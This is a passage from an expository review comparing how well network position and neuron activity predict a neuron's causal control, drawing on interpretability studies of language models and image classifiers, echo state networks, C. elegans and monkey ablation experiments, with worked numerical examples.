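Gradient scores are much more accurate in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with actual interventions in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, so finding that the scores are accurate in one model doesn't show that they will be accurate in another.

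Zhang and Wang (2026) analyse the error in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For a single neuron, the effect of an intervention is

effect = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change² + remainder

where the curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Suppose the output is a² and an experimenter changes a from 3 to 1. The gradient is 6, so the estimate is 6 × −2 = −12. The curvature is 2, so the second term is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, and the corrected estimate of −8 is exactly right.

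Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first and use the ratio as a warning sign. In the example, the ratio is 4/12, or 0.33. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. They recommend calculating the ratio for each component and correcting only the estimates with a high ratio. For large changes, they split the correction into several steps. With five steps, this reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%.

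The curvature comes mainly from later parts of the network. In three families of models, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Looking at the neuron alone is therefore not enough to tell which scores are unreliable.

The warning sign is also reliable only if the network is smooth. A ReLU has no curvature on either side of its threshold, so the ratio can be 0 even when ablating a neuron switches off a ReLU and the estimate is far too high.

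Another option is to measure some of the effects directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the errors for many components on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. The researchers intervened on a sample of neurons with high, medium and low scores, calculated the median error, and added it to the scores of the neurons they had not measured. They used their remaining measurements on the neurons with the highest scores. With 256 measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same amount of computation to measure only the highest-scoring neurons.

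Using more prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues used a few prompts to estimate these recurring errors for attention heads in two Qwen models. Correcting for them reduced the error in the heads' estimated average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%.

Gradient scores are therefore most useful for finding candidate neurons in a large network. They are more reliable when the planned change in activity is small and when a sample of interventions in the same model, on the same task, has confirmed them. Showing that a particular neuron controls a behaviour requires intervening on it, especially if someone plans to switch it off.

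An active neuron can score near zero because of saturation, a closed gate or routes whose effects cancel, so a claim that it has no control also needs to be tested by ablation. The ablated sample should include active neurons with low scores, because ablating only the highest-scoring neurons would miss these cases.

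## Measuring position and testing whether it predicts control

Testing whether position predicts control requires a measure of position based on the wiring alone. Many such measures exist, and they can rank the same neurons very differently. Experiments on simulated networks and living worms show that some of these measures help predict which neurons matter to the network's behaviour, but the experiments rarely test whether activity would have predicted the same thing.

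### Five measures of position

Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, in its first hidden layer, two more, C and D, in its second, and one output. It has five connections:

- A to C, with weight 1
- A to D, with weight 4
- B to C, with weight 2
- C to the output, with weight 4
- D to the output, with weight −1

The table gives five measures of each neuron's position.

| Neuron | Depth | Out-degree | Outgoing weight | Closeness | Sum over routes to the output |
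|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Depth is the number of the neuron's layer, counting from the input. Out-degree is the number of outgoing connections, and outgoing weight is the sum of their weights, ignoring signs. Closeness is higher for neurons that can reach many others in few steps. There are several formulas for it, and this one adds up 1/distance for everything the neuron can reach. A reaches C and D in one step and the output in two, so its closeness is 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. The last column is the sum of the products of the weights along each route to the output, which for A is (1 × 4) + (4 × −1) = 0.

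A ranks first on out-degree, outgoing weight and closeness. But if the network is linear, removing A never changes the output, because its two routes cancel. B has only one connection, and its weight is modest, but B's sum over routes is twice as large as any other neuron's. If the signs of the routes were ignored, A and B would tie at 8.

Only the last measure accounts for the weights of all routes to the output. Out-degree, outgoing weight and closeness describe a neuron's place in the network as a whole, so they stay the same whichever output a researcher wants to explain, even though different neurons might control each one.

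### Structural position and downstream gain

In a linear network, the sum over routes is the neuron's downstream gain. If C and D are ReLU neurons, the gain also depends on which of their gates are open:

| Open gates | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0 | 8 |
| C only | 4 | 8 |
| D only | −4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The wiring is the same in all four rows, so every structural measure is too. If C's gate is open on every input and D's on half of them, A has an average gain of 2, although its sum over routes is 0. A researcher could use average gain to measure position, but finding it requires running the network on data, so the result would depend on the activity of C and D. A structural measure keeps position separate from activity but predicts gain less accurately.

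Measures that only count connections can't rank the neurons within a fully connected layer. Every neuron there connects to every neuron in the next layer, so all of them have the same depth, out-degree and closeness. These measures are therefore most useful in sparse networks, such as brains and many recurrent networks. Measures that use weights can rank neurons in a fully connected layer, but in a ReLU network rescaling changes a neuron's outgoing weight and its sum over routes without changing what the network does.

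### Removing hubs

A hub is a neuron with far more connections than most. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (Jagdev, Bertram and Yu, 2026) tests whether hubs matter more than other neurons. It simulates a network of 1,000 spiking neurons, with a few hubs and many neurons that have few connections. Spiking neurons send brief pulses rather than continuous numbers, so their activity is measured as a firing rate.

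They removed the hubs, the 7.5% of excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire) with the most connections. In one comparison they removed the same number of excitatory neurons at random, and in another they removed random connections, as many as the hubs had. The second comparison matters because removing hubs removes more connections than removing the same number of typical neurons.

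| Removed | Peak response to a stimulus | Best signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50 Hz | 20 |
| Random neurons | slightly lower | 17 |
| Random connections | about 38 Hz | 13 |
| Hubs | about 10 Hz | 11 |

The peak response is the network's highest average firing rate after a brief stimulus to 20 neurons. Without its hubs, the network responded much more weakly, and its response peaked about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus began instead of 50. The loss of connections alone can't explain the weaker, later response.

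The signal-to-noise ratio measures how regularly the network fires when only random noise drives it. The difference in this ratio between removing hubs and removing random connections was small, so the number of lost connections may account for most of the damage.

Jagdev and colleagues ranked neurons by incoming and outgoing connections combined. Neurons with many incoming connections may also fire more often, and neither of the experiment's controls matched the highly connected neurons for firing rate. The experiment shows that highly connected neurons, as a group, have more control over the network, but this could be partly because they are more active.

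### Pruning by centrality

Measures like out-degree and closeness are often called centrality measures. In *Centrality-Based Pruning for Efficient Echo State Networks* (2026), Laudari used several of them to decide which neurons to remove from echo state networks of 200 to 700 neurons. Laudari removed the neurons with the lowest scores, retrained the output weights, and measured the prediction error on a chaotic time series and on electricity demand.

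Three of the measures were:

- outgoing weight, as defined above
- total strength, which adds up the sizes of all incoming and outgoing weights
- signed balance, which is the sum of the positive weights minus the sizes of the negative ones, divided by total strength

Removing some neurons usually reduced the error. On the chaotic series, pruning a 200-neuron network by signed balance reduced the error by up to 11.3%, compared with 1.1% for total strength. Laudari concludes that the overall strength of a neuron's connections isn't enough to show how important the neuron is. But the ranking of the measures varied. In the 700-neuron network, pruning by total strength reduced the error most on the same task, by 6.8%. In a 500-neuron network that predicted electricity demand, pruning by outgoing weight reduced the error by 44.6% and pruning by total strength by 37.4%.

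These results are weak evidence that centrality identifies the neurons that matter. Laudari compared the pruned networks with the full network but reports no comparison with random removal. On the electricity task, the full networks did worse as they grew, with an error of 0.245 for 200 neurons and 0.635 for 700, so removing almost any neurons might have helped. The error reductions also come from the best of many network sizes, which makes some improvement likely by chance. And because the output weights could change after each removal, the remaining neurons could compensate for the missing ones.

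Signed balance has a further problem if the neurons use tanh, as those in echo state networks usually do. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights changes the sign of its activity. The reversed outgoing weights cancel that change, so the network's output stays the same. But the neuron's signed balance also changes sign, for example from 0.3 to −0.3, so the measure can rank the same neuron high in one network and low in another that behaves identically.

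### Predicting which neurons a worm needs

Biologists have mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2017), Yan, Vértes and colleagues used this wiring diagram to predict which neurons the worm needs for movement, then tested the predictions by killing single neurons with a laser.

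The predictions came from control theory, which studies how to steer a system by choosing its inputs. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* describes the calculation and extends it to pairs and triples of neurons. The inputs are neurons that sense gentle touch, and the outputs are the 95 muscles of the body wall. Researchers count how many muscles could be controlled independently through the inputs, remove a neuron from the wiring diagram, and count again. If the number falls, the neuron should matter for movement.

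For example, suppose one touch neuron drives two muscles through separate chains of the same length. Both muscles receive the same signal at the same time, so the number of muscles the touch neuron can control independently is 1. Breaking one chain leaves this count at 1. If one chain has an extra neuron, its muscle receives each signal a step later. The touch neuron can then set the two muscles independently by sending signals at different moments, so the count is 2, and breaking either chain reduces it to 1. Whether a neuron matters by this measure depends on the whole pattern of routes from the inputs to the muscles.

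Yan and colleagues tested the approach on the DD neurons, a class of motor neurons that relax muscles on the worm's back. They predicted that DD4 and DD5 would matter individually but DD2 and DD3 would not. They found that killing DD4 or DD5 affected movements of the rear of the body, while killing DD2 or DD3 did not. The predictions were also robust to errors in the wiring diagram, such as missing connections.

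Chew, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons*, describe the experiments in detail. They filmed each adult worm for 15 minutes and measured 702 features of its movement. Control worms went through the same handling without the laser. The researchers tested DD2 and DD5 in two experiments, each with 22 to 29 worms per neuron. They tested DD3 and DD4 in only one, with 21 and 18 worms respectively. They also killed a neuron called PDB, whose function nobody had investigated before.

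Of the studies in this section, Yan and colleagues' comes closest to comparing similar neurons in different positions, because the DD neurons belong to the same class. They also made their prediction from the wiring before testing it on living animals. However, the study covers only a few neurons, and they didn't test whether differences in the neurons' activity would have given the same prediction. The successful measure was also much more specific than out-degree or closeness, since it took account of both the inputs and the outputs that matter for the behaviour.

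The neurons a network needs can change with the behaviour, even when the wiring stays the same. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, searched for small sets of neurons that could perform a task in a simulation based on the wiring of a fruit fly's nervous system. They always kept the neurons that received the stimulus and those that drove the muscles. For two runs that differed only in the task, the best sets they found had 155 and 149 neurons. Of the 11 removable neurons that appeared in either set, only 3 appeared in both.

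No fixed ranking of neurons by position could predict both results, but a measure of each neuron's routes to a particular output might. However, the search may not find the smallest sets, and Mahdavi and colleagues found that different sets of neurons can sometimes do the same job, so some of the difference between the two tasks could come from the search.

### Direct and indirect influence

In a recurrent network, a signal can go round the same loop many times, so the number of routes is infinite. If W is the table of weights between the neurons, W gives their influence on one another after one step, W² after two, and so on. One can add up all the routes and give less weight to longer ones:

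total influence = αW + α²W² + α³W³ + …

Here α is a discount between 0 and 1. If a neuron connects only to itself, with a weight of 0.5 and no discount, the sum is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. With a weight of 0.9 it is 9, and with a weight of 1 it grows without limit. A related measure, communicability, divides the k-step term by 1 × 2 × … × k, which makes long routes count for very little.

In *A General Framework for Characterizing Optimal Communication in Brain Networks*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) tested such measures in models of the human brain. Each node was a brain region rather than a neuron, and the wiring came from scans of 70 people. They removed about 7 billion combinations of regions and used Shapley values to calculate each region's influence on every other. Communicability correlated with this influence at 0.94. A measure with a gentler discount, which they fitted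 to the results, explained 99.7% of the variance.

The main model was linear, which makes influence a sum over routes by definition, so this agreement is not very surprising. It is more informative that the pattern of influence hardly changed when the researchers made the regions respond through tanh (R² = 0.98) or oscillate (R² = 0.94), so the wiring between regions mattered more than how each region processed its input.

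But the same approach failed in a model of the mouse brain with 112 regions and one-way connections. There the fitted measure had a correlation of only 0.21 with influence, compared with 0.92 in a 29-region model of the macaque brain. Fakhar and colleagues suggest that network size may be part of the reason, but haven't tested this systematically. None of these models had negative weights, so routes could not cancel as they do for neuron A. The study also measured influence on other regions, not on behaviour.

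Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag studied echo state networks, which have negative weights, in *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022). The influence of one neuron on another followed the wiring in badly tuned networks but was largely independent of it in well-tuned ones. They explain the difference by separating direct influence, which passes through a connection between two neurons, from indirect influence, which passes through other neurons.

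The scale of the weights could produce this pattern. Suppose neuron 1 connects to neuron 3 directly, with weight 0.2, and indirectly through neuron 2, where both connections have weight 1. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the weights by the same number.

| Multiplier | Direct influence | Indirect influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Most of the influence comes from the direct connection when the multiplier is small, but from the indirect route when it is large, so the weight of the direct connection is then a poor guide to the total. Similarly, in the brain models, a region's influence on its neighbours depended less on the weights of its direct connections to them when long routes were discounted less.

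The result for well-tuned networks is therefore evidence against simple measures such as outgoing weight, which count only direct connections. Position in the broad sense could still matter, because indirect influence also travels along connections. But in the networks that work best, a neuron's own connections may reveal little about its control.

### Routes that carry no signal

A route in the wiring diagram doesn't guarantee that a signal will get through. In *From communication to computation in neurons-on-a-chip*, Barros (2026) simulated cultures of 15 living neurons whose connections an engineer could arrange in advance, using nine wiring patterns and 20 versions of each. Barros stimulated one neuron in each simulated culture and recorded which others fired in response.

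When every neuron connected to every other, 99.5% of the neurons responded to at least half of the stimuli. When the neurons formed a chain, a route led from the stimulated neuron to every neuron after it, but only 34.6% of them responded that often. The probability of a response generally fell with each additional step from the stimulated neuron, by an amount that depended on the wiring pattern.

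Barros also tested whether a neuron's closeness predicts how it responds. Among neurons at the same distance from the source and in the same kind of network, those with higher closeness were less likely to respond. Closeness had no clear association with firing rate, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

This finding concerns activity rather than control. Closeness measured how easily each neuron could reach others, while a neuron's response depended on the signals that reached it. Barros didn't remove the central neurons, so they could still have had considerable control over the rest of the network when they did fire. The result suggests that the most central neurons aren't necessarily the most active, so researchers may be able to find networks in which position and activity give different predictions about control.

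### Weight size and Shapley values

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether neurons with larger weights have more control in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had one hidden layer of between 5 and 200 neurons. They measured each hidden neuron's contribution to accuracy using multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis with zero ablation, and compared it with the average size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

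They trained three versions of each network: one without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), one with an L1 penalty based on the sum of the weights' sizes, and one with an L2 penalty based on the sum of their squares. They repeated each version ten times.

| Training | Correlation between weight size and Shapley value |
|---|---|
| No penalty, up to about 50 neurons | Close to zero |
| No penalty, more than about 50 neurons | Rises with the number of neurons |
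| L1 or L2 penalty | Higher at every size, especially with L1 |

About 50 neurons were just enough to do the task well. Dixit and colleagues suggest that in a network of this size every neuron has to contribute, so weight size is a weak predictor of which ones matter most. Larger networks have more neurons than they need, so a few neurons with large weights can dominate. The penalties strengthen this pattern by pushing unnecessary weights towards zero.

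Removal experiments in networks with 200 hidden neurons support this account. With a penalty, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without a penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%, and removing the other 160 reduced it slightly. Much of the correlation in the penalised networks could therefore come from the difference between used and unused neurons. The correlation may be weaker evidence about the order of the neurons in use.

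Rescaling offers another possible explanation if the neurons are ReLUs. Rescaling a neuron with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v can change both weights but not their product. For a given product, the L2 penalty u² + v² and the L1 penalty |u| + |v| are both smallest when the weights are equal in size. Both penalties therefore favour the version of the network in which a neuron's weights reflect its contribution. Without a penalty, the training objective has the same value for that version as for one with very unequal weights.

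These results don't separate position from activity, because Dixit and colleagues averaged the incoming and outgoing weights together. All the neurons were also in the same layer. The experiment shows that whether weight size predicts control depends on the network's size and training, so a correlation from one network may not hold in another.

### One dominant expert in Mixtral

Dixit and colleagues also applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. In each layer, a router chooses two experts for each token. An expert is an entire MLP, so a result about experts doesn't show how control varies between single neurons. The researchers estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

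The depth at which experts had the most control depended on the task. Early layers contributed to all the tasks. When the model named capital cities, the first and last layers mattered most and the middle layers contributed little. Arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers. When the model had to identify the language of a sentence, the first few layers contributed most, followed by the middle ones.

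Expert 3 in what the researchers call the first layer stood out on every task. They count from zero, so it is the fourth of eight experts in the second of 32 layers. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in the layer made no significant difference. All eight have the same depth and connections to the rest of the model, so depth alone can't explain why Expert 3 matters more than the others.

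The dominant expert's control might come from its activity. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes experts that produce extreme values, up to 100,000 times as large as other activations in the model. These values persist through almost all later layers, and in Mixtral they arise in a single early layer. If the dominant expert is their source, it has both an early position and an extreme output, and its high Shapley value doesn't show which of the two gives it so much control. Its control could also come from the router selecting it more often than the other experts.

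Experts differed just as clearly on a set of school maths problems, where the full model's accuracy was about 65%. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-contributing expert. Removing the 40 that contributed most reduced accuracy to zero.

### Large individual weights

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested weight size at a much finer scale. They use "neuron" to mean one weight, a single connection between neurons, so setting it to zero leaves the rest of the actual neuron working.

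Chen and colleagues ranked every weight in three image classifiers by size, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set that weight to zero. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. They describe this overlap as low, but unrelated rankings would give only 10%, so large weights were still more likely than others to matter.

As groups, the largest weights mattered much more. The researchers divided the weights of the classifier ResNet-18 into tenths by size and added the same amount to every weight in one tenth at a time. On a standard set of small photographs, this had the following effects:

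| Weights changed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Largest tenth | 45.2 |
| Second-largest tenth | 14.7 |
| Smallest tenth | 1.3 |
| Random tenth | 6.3 |

The low overlap may be partly due to noise. Chen and colleagues point out that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than the measurement error, which makes the ranking by importance unreliable. They also report no estimates of how much results would vary between repeats.

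In a third experiment, they set groups of weights to zero, kept them there, and retrained the rest of the network. Networks that had lost their largest tenth of weights didn't recover. In the two larger classifiers, most of this lasting damage came from losing a narrow band of weights around the top 0.1%. These classifiers recovered almost fully from losing other groups of large weights.

The position of these weights might explain why removing so few of them can do so much damage. Chen and colleagues ranked the weights of all layers together, and small layers often have larger weights. The first layer of a standard ResNet-18 contains 9,408 of about 11 million weights, or just under 0.1%. If many of the largest weights are in one small layer, removing them could block most of the routes from input to output. Comparing weights within each layer would show whether size still predicts damage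 when depth is the same.

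## Testing activity as a predictor in recurrent and image networks

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether neurons whose firing closely tracks an animal's decisions help to make those decisions. Two rhesus monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, judged its overall direction, and answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers studied the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where many neurons fire faster and faster as evidence for one of the targets builds up.

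For each neuron, the researchers calculated the choice probability, which measures how well its firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. A value of 0.5 means no relation. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area at a time.

| Area | Average choice probability | Loss of sensitivity to motion after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 68.5% |
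| LIP | 0.70 | 3.7% (not significant) |

The activity in LIP was much more closely related to the decisions, but silencing it had no measurable effect on them. Electrodes confirmed that the drug had silenced the neurons. Silencing LIP also made the monkeys choose the target on the affected side less often in another task, where they could look at either target.

Other parts of the brain might have taken over from LIP. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. But Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys and found that this did affect their choices. In the first 100 trials, the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. The bias faded over a few hundred trials, although the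 neurons were still silent. In three of the monkeys, it also weakened from one session to the next.

This resembles self-repair in language models, and it means that an ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the ablated neurons have no causal role. However, Jeurissen and colleagues mainly found a bias towards one side, and the effect on sensitivity differed between animals, so their result doesn't show that LIP matters as much as MT for telling directions apart.

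### Thirty sine waves and one neuron

To study how activity and contribution can differ, Fakhar and colleagues began with a single imaginary neuron. It received 30 sine waves, made from five amplitudes and six frequencies. They used MSA, which averages an element's effect over many combinations of the others, to calculate each wave's contribution to the output at every moment. They tried three rules for the output:

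- When the neuron added up the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself.
- When it doubled the sum, each contribution was twice as large as the wave but had the same shape.
- When it applied tanh to the sum, the contributions had different shapes from the waves.

The shapes change in the third case because the effect of one wave depends on the others. Suppose there are only two inputs, and the first is 1. The table shows how much the first input adds to tanh(sum) when it joins before or after the second. Its contribution is the average of these two amounts.

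| Second input | Added when joining first | Added when joining second | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The first input has the same activity in every row, but its contribution falls by half. The output of tanh can't exceed 1, so the first input can add little when the second is large.

Activity still ranks the inputs correctly at any given moment. Tanh always rises with its input, so adding a larger number to any group of inputs raises the output more than adding a smaller one. The input with the larger value therefore contributes more. The ranking can fail only if the inputs also differ in how they connect to the output, as they do in a trained network.

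### The echo state network

Fakhar and colleagues then trained the output weights of their echo state network, which had 36 tanh neurons, on the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic time series. They used 2,500 steps for training and validation, then disconnected the series and let the network continue it alone. The network's mean squared error over a 500-step test was 0.0049.

To remove a neuron, they set all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, then retrained the output weights to keep the damaged network stable. Each neuron's contribution was a time series.

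Neurons' activity differed from their contributions much more than the researchers had expected. They had thought activity would still be a good guide to contribution. The activity of neuron 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution to the output was large. Across neurons, the correlation between activity and contribution over time ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The neurons with the most positive correlation, the most negative correlation and no correlation all had very similar activity.

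The output weights partly explained these differences. Neuron 22 had the largest output weight, and its contribution varied widely although its activity varied little. Neuron 12 had the smallest weight and showed the reverse. A neuron with a medium weight fell in between. The analysis gave the same pattern with 50 random seeds.

If neurons affected the output only through their own output weights, every correlation would be exactly 1 or −1, because multiplying a signal by a constant doesn't change its shape. The weaker correlations must therefore come from each neuron's effects on the other neurons, or from the retraining.

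These results support the idea that a neuron's connections help to determine its control. They are weaker evidence that activity is uninformative, for several reasons:

- The correlations compare each neuron's activity with its own contribution over time. They don't show whether the more active of the 36 neurons tended to contribute more.
- The sign of a correlation is partly a matter of convention. Reversing the signs of all of a tanh neuron's weights would turn a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8 without changing the output.
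- Tanh is almost a straight line near zero. If neuron 32 had incoming weights ten times smaller and outgoing weights ten times larger, the network would behave almost identically, so the neuron's low activity is largely a matter of scale.
- Retraining the output weights lets the remaining neurons compensate, so the contributions don't measure the effect of removal alone.

The evidence also comes from small networks and only two tasks. In the second task, a network of 100 neurons had to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency, and the neurons' activity again differed from their contribution. Fakhar and colleagues suggest that in deep networks the link between activity and contribution weakens with each layer, up to some limit, but they haven't tested this.

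### A network that keeps track of its location

More recently, Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained all the weights of a larger recurrent network, whose 512 ReLU neurons control an agent on a virtual track. The agent earns a reward by stopping in a particular zone. On half of the training trials nothing marks the zone, so the network has to compute the agent's location from its speed.

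The researchers divided the network's activity into principal components, which are patterns across many neurons, ranked by their share of the total variance, and held one component at a time at its average value. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it constant reduced performance on unmarked trials by 93%. Holding the third component constant seemed to matter only when the agent moved at unfamiliar speeds, even though that component varies more. The network needed both of the first two components, which represent location, so variance was still a useful guide at the top of the ranking.

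Hawes and Nolan measured each neuron's control by cutting its signals to the other recurrent neurons and recording how far the agent's preferred stopping place moved. They left the neuron's connections to the output layers intact, so the resulting score covers only its indirect effects. Neurons with similar firing patterns often had very different scores. They could move the stopping place in a predictable direction by changing the activity of fewer than 2% of the neurons, chosen for their measured effects on behaviour. They needed larger groups when they chose neurons by their share in the principal components.

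Choosing neurons by their measured effects gives that method a built-in advantage. But neurons with similar activity still differed in their control over the network, which suggests that something besides activity affects it. Connections are a likely candidate, because the strongest patterns in the network's wiring linked groups of neurons with similar scores.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

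In image classifiers, researchers have mostly studied selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's activity differs between classes of image. Many had singled out neurons that respond mainly to one class, on the assumption that these are important. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption using the index

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

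where m is the neuron's average activity on the class that activates it most and r is its average on all the other classes. If m is 6 and r is 2, the selectivity is 4/8 = 0.5. Multiplying the neuron's activity by a constant doesn't affect the index, so a neuron can be highly selective and barely active.

They ablated units one at a time in three ReLU networks and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in loss. In the two convolutional networks, a unit was a whole channel. They chose zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

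| Network | Relation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, handwritten digits | Rank correlation of 0.095 |
| 11 layers, CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation of −0.428 |
| 50 layers, ImageNet | Selective channels no more important than others |

Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance and might even be harmful. They also found that ablations in early layers did more damage in all three networks, and that selectivity rose with depth in the two convolutional ones. Together, these two trends can produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance across a whole network, whatever their relation within each layer.

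### How pooling layers can reverse a correlation

Take six invented neurons in two layers. The table gives their activity and two possible sets of values for their control.

| Neuron | Layer | Activity | Control in network 1 | Control in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| S | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| T | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| U | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

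In network 1, the more active neurons within each layer have more control, so the rank correlation is 1 in both layers. But across all six neurons the correlation is −0.54, because the less active layer has more control. In network 2, activity and control are unrelated within each layer, but the correlation across all six neurons is 0.79. Pooling the layers can therefore hide a relation, reverse it or create one. Statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox.

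Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found such a reversal in trained networks. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to recognise either digits or clothing, and larger ones with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They averaged their results over 50 networks each for digits and clothing, and over 35 for CIFAR-10.

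For ReLU neurons, they recorded only whether each neuron was active on an image and used this to calculate three scores:

- Entropy is highest when a neuron is active on half of the images. It is 1 bit in that case and 0.47 bits if the neuron is active on 10% of them.
- Mutual information is how much one learns about an image's class from whether the neuron is active.
- Kullback–Leibler selectivity is how much the neuron's behaviour on its most distinctive class differs from its behaviour on images in general.

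They then ablated more and more neurons, starting with the lowest-scoring. If a score predicts control, this should do less damage than ablating in a random order. Across a whole digit network, it did more damage than random ablation when they ranked neurons by entropy or mutual information. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in those trained with dropout.

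Within single layers, the result was usually the opposite. Ablating neurons with low mutual information did less damage than ablating random ones, and ablating those with high mutual information did more. Selectivity generally gave the same result, and entropy gave a weaker version of it. The results differed because first-layer neurons tended to have lower scores, but the network depended on them more. Ablating neurons across the whole network from the lowest score up therefore removed almost all of the first layer before reaching the second, where many neurons were redundant.

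In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, about 70 of the 250 neurons appeared to be active. Ablating those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while ablating all the others had almost no effect.

The relation within layers was weak in networks with sigmoid neurons, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, and in networks trained with batch normalisation, which standardises the numbers in each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer of their CIFAR-10 network separately, they still found a negative correlation in the early layers and none in the later ones, so pooling across layers doesn't fully explain their results. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason, since their convolutional networks used it.

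Amjad and colleagues also point out that scoring neurons individually can't detect redundancy or cooperation between them. For example, if the class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is active, the activity of both together determines the class, even though the activity of either one alone may carry no information about it.

### Ranking within layers first

A researcher can avoid the pooling problem by making the comparison in steps:

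1. In each layer, rank the neurons by activity and by control, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
2. Compare the layers with one another, to see whether average control changes with depth or with the number of neurons in the layer.
3. Calculate the correlation across the whole network, and report it alongside the results of the first two steps.

In network 1, the first step would show that activity predicts control perfectly within each layer, and the second would show that neurons in layer 1 have more control on average. These results would explain the correlation of −0.54, since activity and depth both predict control and depth has the larger effect.

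The first step compares neurons at the same depth, but those neurons can still differ in their outgoing weights. A full test of activity would also compare neurons with similar weights. The echo state network has no layers, so a researcher could group its neurons by output weight instead of by depth.

In ReLU networks, the second step shouldn't rely on raw activity, because rescaling alone may explain a difference in average activity between two layers.

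### Activity and selectivity together

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) compared activity, selectivity and the effects of ablation in three small convolutional networks that recognised digits, handwritten Japanese characters and items of clothing. They mapped each network, placing neurons that responded similarly to the test images close together, and coloured the map by each measure in turn.

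The neurons most selective for a class weren't necessarily the most active on images of that class, and neither group matched the neurons whose ablation affected the class most. Meyes and colleagues concluded that activity, selectivity and the effect of a single ablation are each insufficient to show how important a neuron is. They include ablation because an ablated neuron may matter only as part of an important route through the network.

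This is fairly weak evidence about activity. The researchers compared the maps by eye and didn't calculate how well one measure predicts another. They also showed each neuron's activity on a single example image but its ablation effect over all the test images of a class, so a neuron could be barely active on that image and active on most others.

A later study measured the damage directly and kept the layers separate. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined four classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They used 50 classes of image for AlexNet and eight for the others. For each class, they divided every layer into 16 equal groups of neurons, in two stages:

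1. They split the layer into four bands by selectivity, defined here as a neuron's average activity on the class minus its average on other classes.
2. They split each band into four groups by average activity.

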